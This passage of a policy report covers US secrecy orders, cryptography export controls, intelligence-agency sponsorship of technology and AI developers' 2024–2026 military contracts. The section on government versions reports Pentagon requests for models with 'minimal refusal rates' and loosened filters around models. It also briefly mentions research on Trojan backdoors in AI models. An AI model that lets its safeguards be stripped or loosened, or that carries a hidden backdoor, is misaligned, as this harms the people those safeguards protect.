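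John Doe orders are the most open to constitutional challenge, because they forbid private people to speak about their own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2013* (2013) found no sign that anyone had brought such a challenge in court. Nestor attributes this to the small number of cases and to procedure, since inventors struggle to get a hearing while an order is in force and may no longer have standing to sue once the government lifts it.

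### The wartime orders

Secrecy orders are now too rare to show how they would affect an industry. The Patent Office issued 1,171 of them for 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015. During the Second World War it issued about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 applications. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses those wartime orders to measure the effects.

Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in the archives of three wartime agencies, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. To measure the effect on firms, he tested whether the change in their patenting from before to after the war varied with the share of their wartime applications that the government had made secret. To measure the effect on other inventors, he used the fact that the program ended abruptly. The government lifted most of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention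 from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared the secret patents from each period with non-secret patents from the same field and year by counting how often later patents cited each.

Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a technology were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small firms and firms without contracts from the government's wartime research office. Patent records cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross leans toward the first explanation because small firms reacted more, even though large firms should have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

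Longer secrecy also reduced later work by others. Among firms without research contracts, later inventors were nearly 15 percent more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940, relative to non-secret patents. The gap appeared mostly in patents filed three or four years later and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions rather than forgotten ideas. He found a similar pause in sales at the chemical company Du Pont. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from patents never reviewed for secrecy appeared in its product catalogs, but almost none from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

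The orders seem to have kept technology out of print. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become more common in other patents and in books until 1945. This is decent evidence that the orders limited publication, although other wartime security measures also limited it. It doesn't show whether the orders prevented espionage, since a foreign agent's copying of a document would not have left a trace in American books.

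The study suggests that broad secrecy would hurt small AI companies more than large ones, and would hurt companies with government customers least. Wartime contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and Gross detected no drop in citations to these contractors' patents.

### The NSA and academic cryptography

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on codes, and did it in secret. Computers then gave banks and other businesses a reason to want encryption, and university researchers began to publish on it. The NSA worried that foreign governments might read the research and adopt ciphers the agency could not break, and that academics might independently discover the principles behind American ciphers.

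In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the academic work on cryptography, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over the field. The foundation's staff replied that they had checked two years earlier and found no such directive covering research. One of the visitors said the NSA would have to get a law passed.

That July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the main professional body for electrical engineers. He warned that researchers who discussed their cryptographic work could be prosecuted under the export laws. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative, as a member of the institute. Few researchers would have known that then, and the regulations were vague enough to make the threat plausible.

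George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on 21 April 1978 for a device that protected computers from intruders. The National Science Foundation had supported his research, and his university's patent foundation had applied for the patent. His department had already sent a technical report on the device to people who asked for it, and the order required him to name the recipients. The press took up the case, and the Patent Office lifted the order in June. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in the open literature.

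At about the same time, Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Inman had approved this one himself. His reviewers had disagreed about whether the device was a threat, and he thought the NSA should err on the side of national security when in doubt. Nicolai accused the agency of trying to keep Americans' calls easy to tap. The patent office lifted the order in October 1978 and granted the patent in early 1980. Inman complained that the publicity had helped market the product.

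He then changed the procedure so that a board of senior NSA staff had to approve every new secrecy order. By 1980 the agency had only seven in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. It also tried to gain influence through funding. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a leading academic cryptographer, that it would not fund parts of his research. Inman explained that the NSA wanted to fund that work instead. Adleman said he would not take the agency's money in the present climate, and he worried that it might end his funding if he refused to let it classify his results.

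Inman wanted legal authority over cryptography like the government's authority over atomic energy, but he also began to negotiate. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group that included the NSA's general counsel, Davida and representatives of the main professional societies. In May 1980 the group voted 7–1 to consider a system for restraining publication. Under the plan it discussed that October, authors would be asked to send papers on a narrow range of topics to the NSA before publication. If the agency objected and the author did not accept the objection, a committee of five people with security clearances would advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to stop the paper. The director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from outside the government.

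The group recommended voluntary review in 1981, over Davida's dissent. Inman had told Congress that a scheme would work only if the researchers it covered agreed to it. The NSA most needed review when an author thought the agency was wrong, but a voluntary scheme could do little in those cases.

### Encryption moves from the State Department to Commerce

The Munitions List classified encryption as a military item even when the product was a telephone scrambler, so exporters needed a State Department license under ITAR. The licensing rules also covered technical data, even when an American shared it with a foreign national inside the United States. In February 1980 the State Department tried to reassure academics by exempting basic theory, but not algorithms with "advanced cryptologic application". Researchers could publish in the United States without approval but needed it to present unpublished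 controlled data at a conference that foreigners attended.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had already advised that ITAR was an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. It thought a narrower system of review before publication might be constitutional if it had clear rules and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed, citing a court of appeals decision that upheld export controls on missile data. The office's opinion was not public until a House subcommittee released it in 1980.

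Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued in 1995. In two rulings in 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that ITAR's licensing of encryption was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

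Between the two rulings, in November 1996, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Commerce was used to handling commercial exports, but many encryption products still needed a license. The order also offered a new legal argument, that the government was controlling encryption software for what it could do rather than for any information it conveyed.

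Patel rejected the Commerce version of the rules too, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed by two votes to one. The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, Commerce relaxed its rules to let people post publicly available encryption source code once they had notified the government, and the larger panel never ruled. Bernstein's case helped end strict licensing, but it left no binding appellate decision on whether the government may license the export of software.

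### Applying these controls to AI

A frontier developer can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent. Inman complained in 1979 that the Act "applies only if an application for patent is made" and the invention is not already public. In 1937 the Army itself had chosen not to file for patents on two inventions by its chief cryptologist, William Friedman, because it considered them too important.

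Trade secrecy suits AI developers because they use their training methods inside their own data centers, where competitors cannot examine them. A patent application would have to explain a method well enough for a skilled engineer to reproduce it. Developers can also charge for access to their models without holding any patents. Those who do file can often publish first, because patent law allows some disclosures in the year before filing. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which took effect in 2013, widened these exceptions and so weakened secrecy orders. An order on a training method published months earlier would achieve no more than the order on Davida did.

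Using the Act more aggressively would probably make this worse. In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to protect the country's "economic security". Gross recounts that industry groups warned this would drive research out of the American patent system. AI developers could leave that system more easily than most manufacturers, since their products reveal less about how they work.

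If a developer did receive a secrecy order, the staffing rules might matter more to it than the lost patent. It could presumably keep using the method, but if the terms resembled Moore's, it would need permission before explaining the method to a new engineer. That would seriously burden a company that hires constantly and often from abroad.

The cryptography controls failed for a more general reason: anyone who understood the technology could reproduce it with few resources. Davida told the House subcommittee that theory and application often differed little in computer science, and that microprocessors could turn an abstract idea into a machine almost overnight. By the 1990s a single student could write a program that the government regarded as a weapon. Academics also held the knowledge, and their careers depended on publishing it.

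A model that costs billions of dollars to train is different on both counts. Only a few companies can afford one, so the government knows which companies to contact, and those companies already guard their weights and methods for commercial reasons. In 1980, the Commerce Department studied whether to monitor technical publications for sensitive information. It decided that monitoring would be expensive and largely useless, partly because the most important knowledge was detailed know-how about design and production, which companies did not publish anyway. Much of what a frontier developer knows about large training runs is know-how of this kind.

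But the cost of training gives no protection once the weights are public, because the government could not recall them, just as it could not recall copies of Snuffle. The underlying ideas can also spread through papers and employees who change jobs, though a rival would still need the money and chips to use them. The failure of the cryptography controls is therefore a good guide to what would happen if the government tried to restrict algorithms or recall open weights, but not to how well it could control weights that a company keeps on its own servers.

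The constitutional argument may also be weaker for weights. Patel and the Ninth Circuit panel protected source code because programmers use it to express ideas to one another, a quality that Mark and Scher find missing in weights. The argument in Clinton's order, that the government was controlling a function and not information, fits weights better than it fitted Snuffle, but it would not fit a research paper about how to train them.

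Inman's condition that the people subject to controls must consent to them would also be easier to meet for frontier AI. He had to persuade thousands of academics, many of whom objected to secrecy on principle and had little to gain from the NSA. A few AI companies that want to keep their methods from competitors and hope to sell to the government have more reason to agree.

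## Intelligence agencies as sponsors of commercial technology

Leonard Adleman refused the NSA's money in 1980 partly because he worried that the agency would want to classify his results. Intelligence agencies have since found ways to sponsor outside work while usually leaving the recipient free to publish or sell it. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set up an investment fund, In-Q-Tel, in 1999. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) pays universities and companies to do research. The NSA's AI Security Center, announced in 2023, offers companies information about threats instead of money.

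### In-Q-Tel

In the late 1990s the CIA wanted technology from Silicon Valley, but small start-ups there had little interest in government contracts. Slides published by the National Academies describe the solution, In-Q-Tel, as an independent nonprofit modeled on the investment groups inside Intel, Motorola and Disney. It works under a five-year charter and an annual contract, and now serves more than a dozen US agencies, including the NSA and the National Nuclear Security Administration.

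In-Q-Tel's *our history* page describes the fund's two main ways of investing. An equity-only investment, typically $250,000 to $500,000, buys a small stake and gives the agencies a view of a new technology. A technology development agreement, typically $500,000 to $3 million, also includes a small stake, but its main purpose is to develop and license technology that meets the agencies' needs. Either way, In-Q-Tel can send a non-voting observer to the company's board meetings. In-Q-Tel (2024) describes itself as a non-controlling investor.

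The government also learns about companies that In-Q-Tel never funds. The fund's staff search magazines, newsletters and blogs for promising start-ups and cold-call them. They look into about 1,000 companies a year and write up their findings for the agencies. Erik German (2025) reports in *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril* that a CIA director of science and technology valued this service because it meant "no surprises".

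One company German describes, Bounce Imaging, launched in 2012 to make a throwable camera the size of a softball. A police officer or soldier tosses it into a room and sees the whole scene on a phone. The company had about ten employees, annual business of about $1 million, and trials with around 100 police agencies. A company at this stage has to pass In-Q-Tel's technical review before it can get an investment. The head of another start-up recalled "a bunch of PhDs" questioning him in his office for two or three months. In-Q-Tel invested an undisclosed sum in Bounce Imaging in 2018, and the company then began working with partners in the Defense Department. By 2025 Special Operations Command was using the camera regularly. The company expected the department to have nearly 1,000 of its systems by the end of that year, and its annual business was on track to reach $15 million.

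After investing in a company, In-Q-Tel arranges trials of its product and passes engineering questions between the company and its future users. These trials can change the product. When an unmanned communications balloon made by Altaeros tore apart in a demonstration, the interested agency suggested buying stronger fabric from one of the military's suppliers. Altaeros did so, and the balloon worked.

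None of this gives the rest of a company's business national-security status. Bounce Imaging still sells to police forces, and in 2025 it was about to make a large sale to a NATO ally. Keyhole, a mapping company, received an In-Q-Tel investment in 2003, and within weeks a Pentagon agency was using its software to support troops in Iraq. Google then bought the company and released the same technology as Google Earth in 2005.

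A company's customers can still restrict what it may say. Bounce Imaging's chief executive cannot name the units that use the camera. Peter Hadrovic, whose company makes a communicator that fits over a back tooth, told German that he could not discuss his customers at all. A development agreement, unlike a purchase of shares alone, could also allow an agency to classify the version of a product adapted for its own use.

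In-Q-Tel announces most of its investments but keeps some private. Its tax filings, which ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc* collects, show revenue of $108 million in the year to March 2024, nearly all of it contributions, and assets of $998 million. They also list executives' pay and the trustees, who include former CIA director George Tenet, but not which agency wanted a particular technology. The companies In-Q-Tel funds sometimes don't know either. Amir Abolfathi, who founded one of them, told Fortune (2013) that In-Q-Tel's money showed that somebody was interested, but not who.

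Critics have objected that In-Q-Tel does not follow ordinary procurement rules and that some trustees had ties to companies it backed. The second objection is hard to answer because public records do not show why the fund chose one company over another.

### Investment sizes and frontier developers

An In-Q-Tel investment matters to a small company partly because other investors follow. The fund has said that commercial investors usually put in about $40 for each dollar it invests. Bill Anderson, the founder of a computer-security start-up, told Fortune that the fund's investment also "puts a little halo around the company" in the eyes of government buyers.

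A frontier developer raises billions of dollars at a time. In-Q-Tel typically invests at most $3 million in a company, which would be 0.03 percent of a $10 billion funding round. The fund's entire assets would cover about a tenth of that round. German estimated that In-Q-Tel had invested at least $1.8 billion over 25 years, but it spread that money over several hundred companies.

The other benefits would matter little to a company of this size, because investors already know it and agencies approach it directly. The government would value having an observer at the company's board meetings, where directors may discuss training plans and unreleased models, but the company would have no reason to allow this for $3 million. In-Q-Tel could probably have more effect on the smaller companies around a frontier developer, such as those that adapt its models for particular agencies.

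### IARPA

IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It funds research and passes the results to the agencies that might use them, but does not run operations or deploy technology itself. Its programs typically last three to five years, and intelligence agencies take part throughout. IARPA has told prospective researchers that it awards money through open competition as far as possible and wants them to publish their results and data.

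Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, told Federal News Network that most of the work was unclassified and openly published, which let other scientists review it. The language program, which developed ways to recognize speech and extract information from foreign languages, has led to more than 650 publications. Another program works on protecting AI systems from Trojan attacks, in which an attacker hides a fault in a model and triggers it later.

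The agencies gain research they can use and outside scientists who understand their problems. A laboratory that accepts IARPA funding for open research can continue its other work unchanged, though patents on the funded research may be subject to the easier test for secrecy orders.

IARPA has moved closer to buying products. In April 2026 it released five AI-focused programs intended to get new capabilities to intelligence agencies faster (IARPA, 2026). Executive Gov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* reports that they use Other Transaction agreements for prototypes. A company that builds a prototype for an agency is more likely than a university laboratory with a research grant to face limits on what it can publish. IARPA may have fewer people to run its programs. DiMolfetta's (2026) *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before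 Clayton vote* reported in July that the acting intelligence chief was cutting the staff of IARPA's parent office by 30 percent.

IARPA is unlikely to change what a frontier developer trains. A program of three to five years would outlast several generations of models, and the developer can pay for its own research without accepting an agency's goals. The developer may still benefit from IARPA's spending by reading the published papers or hiring the people who wrote them.

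### The NSA's AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in 2023. He wanted it partly to prevent foreign actors from stealing American AI capabilities, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. MeriTalk reported that the center would also help companies understand threats to their intellectual property. The NSA now calls AI "super intelligence" and has renamed the center the Super Intelligence Security Center.

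The center sits within the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. Such partnerships are useful because the NSA spies on foreign governments and may learn that one of them is planning to steal a model's weights, while the developer knows how its systems work and can see when somebody is attacking them. By September 2024 the collaboration center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies, and its head, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times (2024) that it was forming a smaller number of partnerships with key AI companies.

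In return for its warnings, the NSA can learn about weaknesses in commercial AI systems and attacks on them. The exchange does not change the models' legal status. But some warnings are classified, so engineers without clearances may have to change how they protect the weights without knowing exactly why.

The center publishes general advice, and in October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined other agencies in issuing guidance on preparing for AI-related incidents. Outsiders learn much less about its dealings with individual developers. The NSA also offers free cybersecurity services to any company that has a defense contract or access to the Defense Department's non-public information.

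In a June 2026 directive, the White House called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to protect frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### Influence without investment

The NSA's recent dealings with frontier developers suggest that an agency can influence them without funding them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a civilian testing center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause it,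 though it is unclear whether all of them did. The discussions had begun in the summer and stayed secret for months.

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers.

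The request to pause went further than Admiral Inman's voluntary review of academic papers because it applied to the research itself, not only to publication. No investment by In-Q-Tel is known to have given an agency a comparable say over a large company's research.

The NSA's expertise explains part of this influence. VandeHei argues that it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis. A developer that finds a possible way to break encryption needs to know how serious the danger is, and the NSA is best placed to judge. The companies also had their own reasons to cooperate, since a stolen method could have harmed their customers and their reputations.

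A developer that refuses a request from the NSA still has to deal with an administration that can restrict exports and award contracts. In October 2026, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton also became the White House's AI czar. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Clayton would lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. A company that shares information with the intelligence agencies is therefore dealing with an official who also shapes the rules for its civilian business.

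The companies have some power too, because the NSA wants their products. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models" (Bennet 2026, *Tim Kosiba*). Two months earlier, parts of the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the government's supply-chain dispute with the company (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Information-sharing probably gives the agency more influence over frontier developers than any investment it could afford, but only while they keep cooperating.

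### Former intelligence officials on company boards

Developers can also gain intelligence experience by appointing former intelligence officials to their boards. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Nakasone, who had retired from the NSA that February (OpenAI, 2024). He joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all of OpenAI's projects.

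OpenAI said it needed to protect its training computers, model weights and customers' data against increasingly sophisticated attacks. It also expected Nakasone to help it work out how AI could improve cybersecurity at institutions such as hospitals, schools and banks. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, saw a different purpose. Roytburg (2024), in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*, quotes him as saying there was "only one reason" to appoint a former NSA director and calling the appointment a betrayal of everyone's rights. He warned people never to trust OpenAI or its products.

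Snowden's statement contained no evidence that OpenAI had agreed to help the NSA spy on its users. The company's explanation is plausible, since foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal its model weights and Nakasone had spent years defending American networks against such services. A retired official has no power to classify a company's work or order the company to hand over data.

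A narrower objection is more persuasive. Nakasone had created the NSA center that seeks partnerships with AI companies, and less than a year later he was helping to oversee security at one of them. Even if he acted entirely in OpenAI's interest, he would probably be more inclined than most directors to trust the NSA's warnings and favor working with it. He also still had to protect the secrets he had learned in office, so the other directors might have to weigh his advice on a foreign threat without hearing all the evidence behind it.

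## AI developers' turn to military customers, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI's usage policy banned all military use until January 2024, five months before Nakasone joined the company's board. Meta had a similar ban for its Llama models, and Google had promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. By February 2025 OpenAI and Google had dropped those commitments, and Meta had made an exception for American security agencies. Most of these decisions changed what customers were allowed to do with a model without changing the model itself.

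### OpenAI's general ban

OpenAI rewrote its policy in January 2024. The old version prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the new version still forbade users to harm others or "develop or use weapons", but no longer mentioned the military. An army could now use ChatGPT for paperwork, programming or network defense.

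OpenAI first said it had rewritten the policy to make it clearer. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, later said the company also wanted to pursue some national-security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix said that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use the technology to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property.

Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, objected that the new policy put legal compliance ahead of safety, even though language models were too inaccurate for war. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought it disingenuous to contribute to "warfighting platforms" while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons. Her objection pointed to a gap in the policy, which did not specify how closely a model could be connected to a weapon.

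The old ban had not kept the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models, because a usage policy is a weak barrier when another company distributes the model. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarizes a WIRED report, based on unnamed sources, that the department was experimenting with them through Microsoft as early as 2023. In May 2024, Microsoft installed GPT-4 on its cloud for top-secret government work. That August, according to Fortune (2024), Microsoft agreed to combine OpenAI's models with targeting and data-analysis software from Palantir, a large defense contractor.

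### Llama and Claude

Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies and their contractors in November 2024. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) listed more than a dozen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, a maker of military drones and software. Oracle was using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents. Scale AI was training it further to help security agencies plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses.

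Bloomberg reported that Meta's exception to its ban on military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses also covered similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The ban, which Mobile World Live described at the time, still applied to everyone else.

Meta did not have to alter Llama for military use, because anyone can download the weights and contractors could make their own versions. For the same reason, Meta could hardly enforce its ban on military use against people who ignored it. Days before Meta announced its permission, Reuters reported that researchers had used an older Llama model to develop applications for the Chinese military. The permission mattered mainly to American contractors, who could not safely build a federal product on a model whose terms forbade it.

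In the same month, Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* explains that both developers relied on contractors to handle security and procurement requirements. A developer that works this way can reach secret networks without building them, and it may fall outside the contract clause in California's SB 53.

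### OpenAI and Anduril

OpenAI went further in December 2024 by announcing a partnership with Anduril to defend against drones. The companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024). The system would help "detect, assess and respond to" attacks in real time.

Employees challenged the plan on internal forums the same day. They asked how OpenAI would stop anyone from using the technology against manned aircraft, and one accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons manufacturer. Others supported the deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports that executives described the work as purely defensive. The executives also argued that democratic governments needed the best technology because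 authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees replied that the United States arms authoritarian allies.

The question about manned aircraft was reasonable because the companies' press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), named "legacy manned platforms" among the threats that American forces face, even though it limited the project to countering unmanned aircraft. The deal was also hard to reconcile with the policy Felix had described in January, since shooting down a drone destroys property.

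### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge after a staff revolt in 2018 over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. Google chose not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

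Google removed both commitments on 4 February 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), it replaced them with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Google said in its announcement, *Responsible AI*, that it would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and would assess whether the benefits of each project substantially outweighed the risks.

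The change made Google's pledge harder for outsiders to check, because compliance now depends on Google's own estimate of benefits and risks rather than on what a product is for. The change did not affect any model or commit Google to building weapons.

### Versions for government users

Commercial chatbots often refuse military requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. A developer that wants to sell to the armed forces can train a more compliant version, loosen the filters around the existing one, or do neither and accept that the model will be less useful.

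The Pentagon wanted OpenAI to build models designed for national security. A contract document that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit provides for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon denied that the phrase appeared in any active contract.

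The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the outlet's request had excluded drafts, but that a government lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed version and then withdrew the confirmation. The final agreement, signed on 27 February 2026, has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted all of its text. The documents show that the Pentagon asked for a more compliant model, but not that OpenAI built one.

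OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would not provide models without safety training, would keep control of the filters, and would run the models only on its cloud.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, reads Google's April 2026 agreement for classified work as requiring the company to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful government use. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a Google statement describing the arrangement as access to its "commercial models" through a programming interface. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can loosen the filters around a model without changing its weights.

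### The companies' limits in 2026

OpenAI now describes its limits on military AI as three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in late November that these were still the company's terms.

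The published contract wording is narrower than the red line on weapons. It forbids the Pentagon to let the system independently direct autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon's policy did not require human control, the clause would not apply. OpenAI argues that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, but in the passage it published, only a directive on testing is dated. OpenAI's better protection is probably technical, since a model that runs only in its cloud is hard to install on a weapon.

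In the principles it published in July 2026, OpenAI also abandoned the distinction between offense and defense that its executives had used to justify the Anduril deal. The principles do not exclude offensive operations, because OpenAI no longer thinks the two can be separated reliably. They allow work on targeting after closer review. People must exercise "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but they need not approve every action if they have set the type of target, the area and the duration. Two and a half years earlier, OpenAI had a general ban on military use.

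Google's agreement has softer limits. The parties state that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google also gave up any right to veto lawful operational decisions. In February 2026, however, it left a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

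Anthropic kept its prohibitions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and in autumn 2026 it was still in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Meta was not among the four developers that received Pentagon awards for frontier AI in July 2025, but contractors can use Llama without Meta having such an award.

### Why the companies changed

Money is the simplest explanation. By October 2024, Fortune (2024) was reporting that OpenAI had begun to pitch its products to the military. But each of the July 2025 awards was worth at most $200 million over two years, a small sum for a frontier developer, so they make more commercial sense as a way into a much larger defense budget. Revenue explains Meta's decision less well, because Meta gives Llama away. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, saw the decision partly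 as a move in the dispute over open models. A government that depended on Llama would have a reason not to restrict open models.

The companies talked more about China and other authoritarian states. Clegg warned that China was investing heavily in open models and that the world would adopt someone's standard. Google wrote that democracies should lead in AI. This is a good argument for supplying some military customers but a poor one for dropping Google's limits on weapons and certain surveillance, because the wording of the old pledge already allowed work on logistics and cyber defense.

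OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a cautious company could do more good by working with the Pentagon than by staying out. According to *Leaked transcript* in Tom's Guide, he warned staff at a meeting that a rival, apparently Elon Musk's xAI, might tell the Pentagon "we'll do whatever you want". Critics answered that this reasoning encourages every company to loosen its limits.

The evidence so far supports the critics. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer, yet two months later Google accepted terms that Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, considered weaker. If OpenAI did get the clause on refusals removed, it had some influence over its own contract but not over Google's.

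Pressure from President Trump cannot explain the first changes. OpenAI dropped its ban a year before he returned to office, and Meta made its announcement the day before he won the 2024 election. Google's decision came two weeks after its chief executive attended the inauguration, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out. That timing alone is weak evidence of political pressure, since Google's rivals had already changed their policies. The pressure was much plainer by 2026, when any company thinking of refusing the Pentagon's terms could see what had happened to Anthropic.

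### Employee protest

OpenAI's staff won some changes in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic shortly before OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the robotics team, resigned over how OpenAI had handled the deal. One employee told KVIA that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government against China but thought the company had rushed the contract.

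Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use the service. Pressure from staff was not the only reason for the changes. Customers were also leaving, and Claude had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's store.

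Google's employees had less success. About 600 signed a letter in April 2026 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, with the number later rising to around 1,000. Google signed a deal for such work anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had drafted an alternative set of limits and oversight rules for government contracts. He writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that nobody in management evaluated it.

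A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists employees had used to organize. Management could also point out in 2026 that several competitors had accepted similar terms. Employees had asked Google to give up one project in 2018, but now they were asking it to withhold its main AI product from a customer its rivals were already supplying.

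More resignations followed in October. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left DeepMind over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined in 2023 and first worked on routing electricity more efficiently. Another DeepMind researcher told Nolan that improvements made for civilian purposes might now help the military harm people. When a company sells the same general-purpose model to civilian and military customers, its engineers cannot avoid contributing to military work simply by choosing a civilian project.

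## Other Transaction agreements and classified deployment

The 2026 contracts that provoked those protests grew out of prototype agreements that the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025. All four were Other Transaction (OT) agreements, which are exempt from most federal procurement rules. The Pentagon can sign them quickly and expand them later. Getting a commercial model running on a classified network is a separate and often slower job.

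### Research and prototype agreements

The *Research projects* section of the U.S. Code, 10 U.S.C. 4021, lets the secretary of defense and the military departments enter into transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants" for basic, applied and advanced research. Most procurement rules apply to contracts and don't cover these transactions, so the two sides can negotiate terms that the rules would otherwise fix.

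Section 4022, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, extends the power to prototypes. A prototype doesn't have to be a new machine. In 2022 Congress added a definition that includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so trying out an existing chatbot on intelligence reports would count. To use the section, the Pentagon must meet one of four conditions:

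- A nontraditional defense contractor, broadly a company that does not usually do defense work, or a nonprofit research institution takes a significant part in the project.
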